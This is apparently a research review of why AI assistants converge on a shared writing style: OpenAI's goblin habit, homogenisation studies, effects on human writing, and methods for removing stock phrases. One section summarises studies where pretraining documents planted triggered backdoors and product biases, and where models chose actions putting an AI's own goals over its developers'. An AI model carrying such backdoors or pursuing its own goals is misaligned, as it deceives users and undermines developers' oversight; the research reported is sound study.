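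The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" option instructed the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in them as in the rest.

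The instruction itself could explain some of that difference, so OpenAI looked at the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reinforcement learning reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher average scores to answers that mentioned a goblin or gremlin. This figure measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, not how strong it was.

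The company applied that reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy character. But during training, creature words also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instruction, and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

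OpenAI inferred a loop from these findings, in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which happen to mention goblins. The model starts mentioning goblins more often, OpenAI uses some of its answers as fine-tuning examples, and the model becomes even more likely to mention them. This loop adds a second route to the selection model. The reward makes the word more common within one training run, and the reused answers carry it into the next.

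OpenAI measured the rise in both words, their concentration in Nerdy answers, the higher reward for answers that used them, their parallel growth outside the Nerdy setting, and the goblins in the fine-tuning data. It did not report an experiment that removed one cause and left the others in place. The evidence that the reward encouraged goblins is strong, because the comparison held the task constant. The spread to other settings is well supported, although something else in training could have raised both rates. The claim that reused answers strengthened the habit has the weakest support, because finding goblins in the data shows that this route existed but not how much it contributed.

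OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy option, it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even compared with GPT-5.4's ordinary answers. Employees noticed as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the mentions.

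GPT-5.5 may have learned to mention goblins from two sources. Its fine-tuning data contained earlier models' mentions of goblins, and the reward that favoured them may also have been active during its own training. OpenAI could have separated the two effects by training one copy on the goblin examples without the reward, and another with the reward but without the examples. If the first copy had mentioned goblins about as often as the examples did, that would have meant the data only passed the habit on and the reward amplified it.

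## Are models, and the people who use them, writing more alike?

The goblin habit spread among OpenAI's own models. If model-written text also carries habits between companies, assistants from different developers should grow more alike, and so might the writing of people who use them. Researchers have looked for both effects, though they have compared the ideas in models' output more often than the style.

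### How alike are models' answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, the project that KQED reported on, took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers then used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared two lists, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

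similarity = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The similarity score is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. Randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Answers from different models to the same request were nearly as close, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. The similarity between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o was 0.81, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, though that is less surprising because both come from Alibaba.

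Two answers to the same request share a topic and some vocabulary even if their ideas differ, so unrelated answers are a weak baseline for judging similarity. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Half of those pairs had similarity scores above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but much of the raw score comes from answering the same question.

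All of these answers came from models, so a shared house style may be one reason even different ideas scored so high. Any part of the score due to that style would count as likeness in the argument about a stock style. Human answers to the same 100 requests would help separate the effect of style from other causes of the high scores, but neither team collected any.

The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that models asked for a metaphor about time appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In 2,150 of the answers collected for the original study, the figures were 90.2% and 3.3%. The river was therefore more dominant than the two-group description suggested, but the models also made many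 rarer comparisons, such as to a pickpocket or a glacier. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided embeddings altogether. He asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and also to pick any word at all. Each model answered eight times, and he counted exact matches. "Serendipity" made up 46% of the freely chosen words. For 20 categories, he could compare the models with people in an older psychology study, using the first example that each person gave:

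| Answer | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak, for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Orange, for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| United States, for a country | 0.2% | 66% |

The models' most common answer had a larger share than the people's in 18 of the 20 categories, averaging 69% against 36%. The people were American undergraduates from around 2004, which explains the last row, and a broader group would probably have varied more. They were also listing as many examples as they could, which is a slightly different task. The human comparison makes this the strongest evidence that models are unusually alike. However, the census measures shared choices rather than the shared register, because a one-word answer has no layout, sentence rhythm or tone.

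### Models talking to models

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, tested conversations among models that received no topic, goal or outside information. In the main experiment, three copies of the same model talked for 1,000 rounds. The researchers ran this three times with each of five models and embedded the text from every ten rounds.

The models kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving further from where it began. The average distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500, measured as one minus the cosine similarity, was only 0.192. In a separate comparison, human discussions on Reddit about matched topics ranged 0.14 further on the same scale.

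Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, including combining models from different families, and none reliably broadened the conversations. One model's vocabulary was 36 times as large at a temperature of 2 as at 0, but its conversations were narrower. Training the models to be more varied made separate conversations less alike, but only because each broke down into different nonsense. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that mixing models did not stop them from converging in coding, hiring and peer review.

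A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in much the same way, so the effect doesn't require conversation between models. The models' weights never changed, so this is different from model collapse. Reddit users can bring in news, links and events from their own lives, and part of the gap probably exists because the models couldn't. The experiment shows how a conversation narrows when nothing new enters it, but it doesn't show that different companies' models are becoming more alike with each release.

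### Is the likeness growing?

To find out whether models are writing more alike, researchers have to compare models from different dates. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) covers 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The researchers gave the models the requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and a standard creativity test, in which the task is to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. They grouped the models by release date and compared only models from different providers.

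On the creativity test, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The direction of change was the same in all 1,000 reruns with different selections of models. But each embedding covered a model's whole list of uses, so part of the change could come from newer models writing lists of similar length and layout. Patel and colleagues recommend testing for such effects.

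In the census, later releases from six major providers tended to give more conventional answers, but most of that overall trend disappeared when Parikh separated small models from flagships. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while several recent Claude models moved away from the common answers.

nostalgebraist (2026), in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, describes a trend in the other direction. To him, older assistants seem more generic than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Their sentences and paragraphs vary less in length, and they seldom change course in the middle of an answer. This is a personal impression, as the title says, but it concerns writing style more directly than the embedding studies do.

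Both trends could be real, since two assistants might each vary their paragraphs more than their predecessors did and still suggest the same unusual uses for a brick. If nostalgebraist is right, mode collapse in style has eased, while homogenisation of ideas may have increased. That would be evidence against the idea that each generation of models must write more uniformly than the last, though new shared habits could still replace the old ones.

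### A shared register with individual fingerprints

Assistants write differently enough that a program can easily tell them apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a classifier on most of them. It identified the right model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Even GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, one of the most similar pairs in *Artificial Hivemind*, could be told apart 97.2% of the time.

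Much of the fingerprint lies in word choice. Shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, so word order matters little. For four smaller chat models, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when an instruction banned lists, bold type and other formatting. Some of the fingerprint also survives rewording, since the classifier still identified more than 90% of the answers after another model rephrased or translated them.

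A classifier can tell two models apart with high accuracy even if the differences between them are small. Suppose that two models differ in 101 small habits, such as whether they open with "Certainly", and that each habit points to the right model 60% of the time. If the habits are independent, a majority vote over all 101 is right about 98% of the time. Real habits are correlated, so a classifier would need more of them, but a few hundred words of text contain enough.

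Two models that a classifier can tell apart can still differ from people in the same direction. Suppose people use a phrase once per million words, one model uses it 30 times, and another uses it 40 times. A classifier can learn to separate the models by the gap between 30 and 40, but a reader will notice only that both use the phrase far too much. The fingerprint results therefore show that assistants don't write identically, but they are compatible with a strong shared style. A fairer test would train the same classifier on five human writers answering the same questions and check whether it separates them more easily than the five models.

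### What makes models alike?

Four explanations are plausible, and they can all be partly true: the questions may be narrow, developers may post-train their models in similar ways, several companies may distil from the same teacher model, and the models may have learned from the same web text.

Narrow questions clearly explain some of the likeness. A river is an obvious metaphor for time, and people favour oaks too. But in the census, models still agreed with each other much more than people did on such questions, so narrow questions don't fully explain the likeness.

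Developers of some open models publish a copy after each stage of training, which shows when the agreement appears. One of these, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave the census's most common answer 23% of the time as a base model and 54% after supervised fine-tuning. Later stages changed little. Part of that jump comes from learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh also looked at the probabilities the models assigned to the six or so most popular answers in each category. Four base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Fine-tuning did not raise that share for OLMo, but it did make the favourite more likely.

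Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this by changing the fine-tuning data. They trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. The data contained no metaphors about time, but the model most often compared time to a river. In another run, they added one example that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt the comparison, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river. Adding one example that matched the model's most common metaphor had a much larger effect, bringing that metaphor to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic.

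Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies similarity but does not introduce it. Their results don't quite support the last part, because fine-tuning did introduce an implausible metaphor for time once the data contained five to seven copies of it. Five copies in about a thousand examples is a lot for one metaphor, but a stock phrase could easily reach that rate in model-written answers.

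OLMo also seems to have picked up "serendipity" during post-training. The base model never produced the word in 199 attempts, while the fine-tuned version produced it 14% of the time. In the fine-tuning data, Parikh found examples of an imaginary tool for generating random words, and "serendipity" was the word it returned most often. A model wrote those examples, so this may be a small case of one model's habit passing to another. Nobody has tested this by retraining the model without those examples.

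Post-training can also make models less alike. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave fairly conventional answers in the census and V3.2 gave some of the least conventional. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that the same post-training methods left OLMo 3 models with different amounts of variety when the data differed. Similar methods alone therefore don't explain why assistants agree, and the content of the example answers also matters.

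Distillation should bring a student closer to its teacher than to other models. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) tested this with models that use software tools. Training a student on Claude Sonnet 4.5's output raised its similarity to Claude from 0.59 to 0.72 and lowered its similarity to a DeepSeek model by 0.05. If several companies distilled from Claude, we would expect their models to become more like it, and so more like one another.

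Two models that often share rare answers are probably connected. Rare answers are better evidence of this than common ones such as "oak", which unrelated models may also share. In the census, models from the same family shared more rare answers than chance would predict. However, the test couldn't single out any particular pair among 5,460, so it is not yet sensitive enough to show that one company distilled from another.

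The role of shared web text is the hardest to isolate. Base models' preferences must come from pretraining, but Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 both learned from text collected after ChatGPT's release, so the source could be human writing, chatbot writing or both. Word frequency doesn't explain the preferences well. Only 14 of the 96 categories had the most common English word among the answers as the models' favourite.

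A direct test would need at least four kinds of model. Researchers would pretrain some models on text from before ChatGPT and others on recent web text, then post-train half of each group on human-written answers and half on model-written ones. They would train several models of each kind on separate samples of text to measure how alike independently trained models become. If models pretrained on recent text resembled one another more than those pretrained on older text did, whichever answers they were post-trained on, web contamination would be the likely cause. No published study appears to have done this, probably because pretraining is expensive. Parikh proposes a cheaper experiment, which would fine-tune one open base model with and without the synthetic examples that contain a favourite word. That would test distillation but not contamination.

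### Do people who use models write more alike?

People's writing may also become more alike when models edit their drafts. In a study published in Nature Human Behaviour, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues examined more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. They also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human-written texts. Rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

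The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, correspondingly falls by 11% to 29%. If every text moved proportionally towards the average, one that started ten points above it would end up seven to nine points above it. The spread narrows noticeably, but the texts remain far from uniform.

The effect on a whole community also depends on how many people use a model. If a quarter of writers have a model rewrite their texts, and this halves the variance among those texts, the variance across the community falls by only an eighth. It could rise if the model also made those texts much more complex, or much simpler, than everyone else's. If use kept growing, the variance would eventually fall again, because most texts would be rewritten ones.

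The rewriting also hid some information about the writers. Programs that predict personal characteristics from a text were on average six percentage points less accurate afterwards. For example, the link between words about friends and how much a writer values loyalty became weaker, while the link between negative emotion words and neuroticism remained. The three models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current assistants.

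In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. Of those 55, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who refused to let the model write any of it. Extensive use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Heavy users were also more likely to report that their essay was less creative and didn't sound like them.

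A neutral essay is close to the "no one answer" reply that Janus noticed in 2022, so people who use models may be picking up the stock style's neutrality. But the researchers randomised only access to the model, and participants decided how much to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write their essay. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this self-selection, though people who hardly used the model would dilute any effect.

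In the second part of their study, Abdulhai and colleagues used essays about self-driving cars that 86 students had drafted in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after comments from an expert. They gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction. The models' revisions also roughly doubled the amount of emotional language.

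The models made large changes even when asked for minimal or grammar edits. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. After Claude Haiku's grammar edit, the essay said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready. The models also had the expert's comments, which often asked for substantive changes, so they may have been following those instead of the narrower instruction. An experiment without the comments would show how much a model changes an essay when asked only to correct the grammar.

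This seems to conflict with Sourati and colleagues' results, in which 87% of rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning. Differences in the instructions and models may explain much of the conflict. A rewrite with a change like Claude Haiku's can also score high, since it discusses the same subject as the original in mostly the same words.

### Model-edited text in the training data

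When a person reports a news story and a model polishes it, the story has a human byline and facts that a person gathered, but also some of the stock style. A developer who wants to train on human writing may include it. *Beyond Via* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell which of four models had polished a research abstract. The classifier was right about 60% of the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing but far below the scores for text that models write from scratch. In a test that included unedited abstracts, it recognised those polished by GPT models quite well, but it also often mistook human writing for a model's. If a developer uses a classifier like this as a filter and makes it less strict to keep more human text, it will usually let more polished text through as well.

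People can also pick up the style without having a model edit their writing. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research that found people's speech contains patterns common in models' writing. A test of authorship could not remove such text from training data, because people produced it.

Model-edited text in the human reference corpus makes the style harder to measure. Suppose people use a phrase once per million words and a model uses it 30 times, an amplification ratio of 30. If a tenth of the reference corpus is model-edited text that contains the phrase at the model's rate, the reference rate rises to 3.9 and the ratio falls to about 8. The model's writing would seem much closer to human writing even though it hadn't changed. This is a good reason to use reference texts from before ChatGPT.

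It also weakens the brake that human text puts on a loop. In the earlier example, developers were 1.5 times as likely to keep answers with a certain phrase, half of the training text was human, and the phrase settled at 3.8%. Now suppose that a model has polished some of that human half, and that the polished texts contain the phrase as often as the model's own answers:

| Share of the "human" text that a model polished | Level at which the phrase settles |
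| --- | --- |
| None | 3.8% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 60% | 20% |

Light editing would add the phrase less often than this, so the real effect would be smaller. But in the third row, the phrase spreads as far as it would if only a third of the data were human, even though the developer believes that half of it is.

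## How hard is the style to remove once it has been learned?

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often once OpenAI had withdrawn the personality that encouraged them. But a favourite word is an easy target, and claim 4 concerns a whole register. "Hard to remove" could mean at least four things:

- Removing the style takes a lot of training, or damages the model's other abilities.
- The style goes away but comes back when the developer trains the model further on something else.
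- The model drops the style when a prompt asks for another voice, and otherwise keeps it.
- The familiar phrases go, but the structure underneath stays.

Some evidence already exists for the last two. Freeburg's chat models stopped using headers and bullet points when told to, but used them when nobody mentioned layout. In *StoryScope*, editing the clichés out of Gemini's stories barely affected the narrative detector. Much less is known about the downsides of removing the style and how likely it is to return.

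### Tendencies that survived post-training

*Alignment Pretraining* provides the best evidence that a pretrained tendency can outlast post-training. The researchers pretrained four models on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most documents about AI removed. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

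The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a choice of two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned action was always the kind that would help an AI pursue goals of its own. The base models chose it this often:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
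| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of answers. Afterwards, with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The gap was 25 points, down from 36 before post-training. The two measurements used different instructions, so the comparison is rough, but much of the gap clearly remained.

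The model that had read about badly behaved AI was an exception, because it ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that seeing many early examples of a bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training. If the same were true of style, a base model that had read a lot of chatbot prose might be easier to steer away from that style. However, the increase in misalignment lasted when the researchers added the bad examples only late in pretraining.

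Good examples also worked well when added late. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1% of base-model training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. This matters for style because developers often add model-written example answers near the end of pretraining, when a fairly small amount of text may have a large effect.

The study is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it seems, because the tendency survived training that was mostly aimed at other behavior. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the scenarios tested deception and the pursuit of power.

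### Planted behaviours and junk text

Even a tiny share of the pretraining text can have a lasting effect. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from documents they had written to plant a behaviour. They tried four behaviours separately, then gave the models ordinary supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation:

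| Planted behaviour | After post-training |
| --- | --- |
| Produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appears | Survived, in up to 100% of replies |
| Repeat the user's prompt when a trigger appears | Survived, most clearly in the larger models |
| Favour one product or false fact over another, with no trigger | Survived as a consistent bias |
| Obey harmful requests when a trigger appears | Did not measurably survive |

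The last result occurred because the models had never properly learned to answer harmful requests, which requires a coherent reply, and not because of post-training. The gibberish persisted through post-training even when only 0.001% of the text, about a million tokens, was poisoned.

The planted documents looked like chatbot conversations in the formats of five existing models. Zhang and colleagues used a format different from all five in post-training, but the behaviours still carried over. This supports the narrower version of claim 3, that chatbot conversations on the web affect how a new assistant replies even if its developer uses a different chat format.

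But the gibberish is a poor stand-in for a writing style because it depends on a trigger phrase. Ordinary example answers never contain that phrase, so post-training doesn't discourage the response to it. A stock style appears in everyday answers, where post-training has the most influence. The biased comparisons are a closer match because they need no trigger, but the developer wasn't trying to remove that bias either.

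*LLMs Can Get “Brain Rot”!* did include an attempt at repair. The researchers trained four finished chat models further on short, very popular Twitter posts, then on a small set of example answers. Llama 3 8B got much worse at reasoning, finding information in long texts and refusing harmful requests. The researchers tried to undo the damage by training on up to 50,000 example answers, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the short posts, and separately on longer, less popular posts.

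The example answers worked better, but a gap remained between the repaired model and the undamaged one:

| Test | Gap before repair | Gap after the best repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science questions with step-by-step reasoning | 20 points | 17.3 points |
| Long texts | 23 points | 9 points |
| Harmful requests | 27 points | 17.4 points |

The researchers conclude that the model had internalised the damage, but the choice of repair data offers a simpler explanation for part of what remained. Most of the reasoning errors came from skipping steps, and the repair examples gave little practice at long reasoning. Their answers averaged just over 100 tokens, a count that probably includes the prompts. Long worked solutions might have repaired more.

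These studies concern choices between actions, planted responses and lost abilities, and none of them tests the assistant style. But they do show that post-training doesn't automatically erase what a model learned before it, so the pretraining mix can still affect the finished assistant.

*Alignment Pretraining* cites research by Ji and colleagues (2025) in which models reverted towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further, and the effect seemed to grow with model size. This would not necessarily bring back a stock style that had been removed. AI detectors seldom flag the text that base models write when continuing a human opening, so reverting towards the base model could make an assistant's prose less stock. The style would return only if the base model already used it when answering questions.

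### Removing thousands of phrases

Developers can remove individual phrases quite easily. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,000 stories by each of several models with human writing and listed the words and phrases each model overused most. Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as people do, and the words "heart", "hammered" and "ribs" in sequence about 1,200 times as often.

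Their sampler works while the model is writing and leaves its weights alone. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and chooses again:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

Here s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. With s = 0.2, the probability falls to a hundredth of its old value. Suppose "tapestry" has a 30% probability in a story about a market, and "patchwork" has 20%. "Tapestry" drops to 0.3%, and the program picks another word. If the user has asked for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" might start at 99% and the next option, "mural", at 0.05%. Even after the cut, "tapestry" is about 20 times as likely as "mural", so the program keeps it.

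At full strength, the sampler removed every banned phrase, including sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y". But going back and rewriting cut the speed of text generation by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, though few users would need lists that long.

To avoid that cost, Paech and colleagues also trained the suppression into the model. Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin. For "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected next token is "Elara", and the preferred ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". For each alternative, the training looks at the gap between two logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

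gap = logit of the alternative − logit of the rejected token

Training widens the gap between the alternative's score and the rejected token's until it reaches a set margin. The default margin is 2, so training stops once the alternative is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected token. Two penalties limit how far the scores can move, and the stricter one applies to all the tokens that the example doesn't mention.

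These are the main results for Gemma, with ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same examples for comparison. Two language models scored the writing and the long stories out of 100, and lexical variety is relative to the untreated model:

| Treatment | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Lexical variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
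| Token-level training, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| Token-level training, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

The token-level method lowered scores on tests of knowledge and arithmetic by at most about three percentage points. It was less successful with Llama 3.3 70B, which began to repeat itself when trained this way. Paech and colleagues had to restrict the training to the model's final layer, and this removed only 66% of the banned patterns.

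Training Gemma with a margin of 16 instead of 2 removed 98% of the patterns, but writing quality fell from 67.8 to 19.6. With a much stronger penalty for changing the scores, quality held up, but only 56% of the patterns disappeared. With careful settings, training can remove most of the listed phrases before quality noticeably drops. This counts against Mahapatra's conclusion that fine-tuning can't fix the "AI voice", at least for the part of that voice that can be listed.

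If the 90% reduction applied equally to every phrase, one that Gemma had used 1,200 times as often as people do would still appear 120 times as often as in human writing. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the quality scores, and in Shaib and colleagues' study, GPT-5's judgments of slop matched those of professional editors no better than chance. Human readers might notice problems or improvements that these scores don't reflect. Paech and colleagues didn't test whether the phrases return after further training or whether the stories' structure changed.

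A developer can also change many features of the style at once. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, suppressing one internal direction made most of the assistants tested write more plainly.

### Fine-tuning on one author

Another way to remove a style is to replace it. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

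The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's text. Both the writers and 516 college-educated readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They chose the AI passage this often, with the percentages for prompting converted from the paper's odds ratios:

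| Question | Readers | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General readers | 51% | 80% |
| Which is better written? | Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Which is better written? | General readers | 57% | 70% |

The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, clichés explained part of the link between a high detector score and the trained writers' dislike of a passage, but this effect nearly vanished after fine-tuning.

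Removing the stock style took very little training. The median cost was $81 per author, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. At $25 per million tokens, the remaining $78 buys about 3 million tokens of training. Training for the least expensive author used less than a million tokens, and having more text by an author didn't improve the results. If the stock style were deeply fixed in GPT-4o's weights, we would expect removing it to take far more training.

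But the experiment doesn't show what the fine-tuned models write by default. The prompts in training and testing asked for the author's style by name, so a model could have learned to use that style only when asked and kept its old one otherwise. The prompts also included a detailed outline of a real passage by the author, so a person had already decided what happened and in what order. Those are the features that identified AI stories in *StoryScope*. As with base models, the detector could also have missed prose that still differs from human writing.

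Chakrabarty and colleagues provide strong evidence that a model already trained as an assistant can cheaply learn another surface style. A developer selling one general assistant has a harder task, because the assistant must sound less formulaic across millions of different conversations without adopting one novelist's voice in all of them.

### Asking newer models to imitate a writer

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may need less training to imitate someone. But published tests still use older models. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026), which asked models to mimic literary and political figures, used the same three models as Chakrabarty and colleagues. The evidence on newer models is mostly personal reports.

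Several of these concern Fable, one of Anthropic's recent Claude models. In *fable is good*, the writer Robin Sloan is astonished by how easily it picked up his very unusual way of organising code, but reports that it can't match his prose. He suspects such models can't do this because they would have to simulate a whole person and their history. Gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory* lists a 2026 post on how close models like Fable are to copying the blogger Scott Alexander, and summarises the answer as "not very" close.

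These judgements could be accurate without being good evidence about the stock style. In *Experiments With Fable’s Fiction*, a writer gave Fable all of their short stories and asked for a new one in the same style. Fable wrote a comic monologue by an official complainer at a government ministry. The opening does not read like a chatbot's answer to a question. Sounding like that particular writer is a much stricter test, which most human imitators would also fail.

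It would be more useful to know how a model writes when the request doesn't specify a style. Someone could ask Fable for 100 stories without naming a style and 100 more after showing it one writer's work, then run the same structural measurements on both sets. If only the second set lost the stock features, the stock style would still be Fable's default, even if it imitated the writer well.

### Protecting variety in preference training

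Developers can also change preference optimisation so that it works against raters' taste for typical text. Lanchantin and colleagues proposed one way to do this in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025). For each prompt, the developer collects several answers, then marks a rare one among the good answers as preferred and a common one among the poor answers as rejected. This trains the model away from its usual answers without rewarding bad writing.

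This should help with mode collapse, but its effect on the stock style depends on what the model already produces. If 1% of a model's good answers avoid the style and the developer collects 16 good answers per prompt, there is only a 15% chance that at least one avoids it. For most prompts, the rarest good answer will contain an unusual idea but still be written in the stock style. A developer could get around this by adding human-written answers to the pool, or by measuring rarity by style instead of content.

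*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly increases the frequency of successful behaviour that the base model can already produce occasionally. If that is right, a base model that can answer a question in many ways gives the developer more alternatives to the stock style. Pretraining would then affect how easy the style is to replace, even where it doesn't make it permanent.

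### Inertia outside the weights

A style can also last because nobody wants to take on the burden of changing it. Forethought makes this argument about assistants' behaviour in general. It describes direct inertia, in which training data carries behaviour from one model to the next, and three other kinds of inertia that don't depend on the weights.

Company processes, users and developers, and public expectations can all make the style harder to remove. Many teams have agreed on a company's rules for its model, the training pipeline may be built around those rules, and the company has already found most of their problems through billions of conversations. Users get attached to a model's manner, as OpenAI found when it tried to retire GPT-4o, and developers' software may rely on how a model behaves. A visible change is also harder to make if the public thinks the old behaviour was right.

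Institutional inertia looks weak for single writing habits, since OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes and acted against its mentions of goblins after people complained. It could be stronger for layout, because if thousands of programs expect headings and bullet points, plain paragraphs may break them. Public expectation might protect the even-handed tone, because a chatbot that took sides would look biased, but it probably wouldn't protect words like "delve".

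Forethought's argument rests mostly on reasoning rather than measurement, and its author is unsure how strong the different kinds of inertia are. It is useful here mainly because it offers another explanation for a lasting style. If five generations of a company's assistants all write with headings, the headings might be hard to train away, or the company might have kept them because customers like them. We can't tell which by observing the finished models. Forethought suggests that companies build datasets and trial models for alternative behaviour in advance. A trial assistant with a different voice would also show how much of the difficulty is technical.

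### Base models that differ only in model-written text

Training otherwise identical base models on different shares of model-written text, such as 0%, 1%, 10% and 30%, could also test entrenchment. No one appears to have run this experiment yet. Researchers would match the topics and kinds of document, so that a higher share didn't also mean more coding tutorials. They would then give every model identical post-training and measure its style before and after, using prompts that don't ask for a particular voice.

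The result could be a simple ratio:

persistence = difference in style after post-training ÷ difference before

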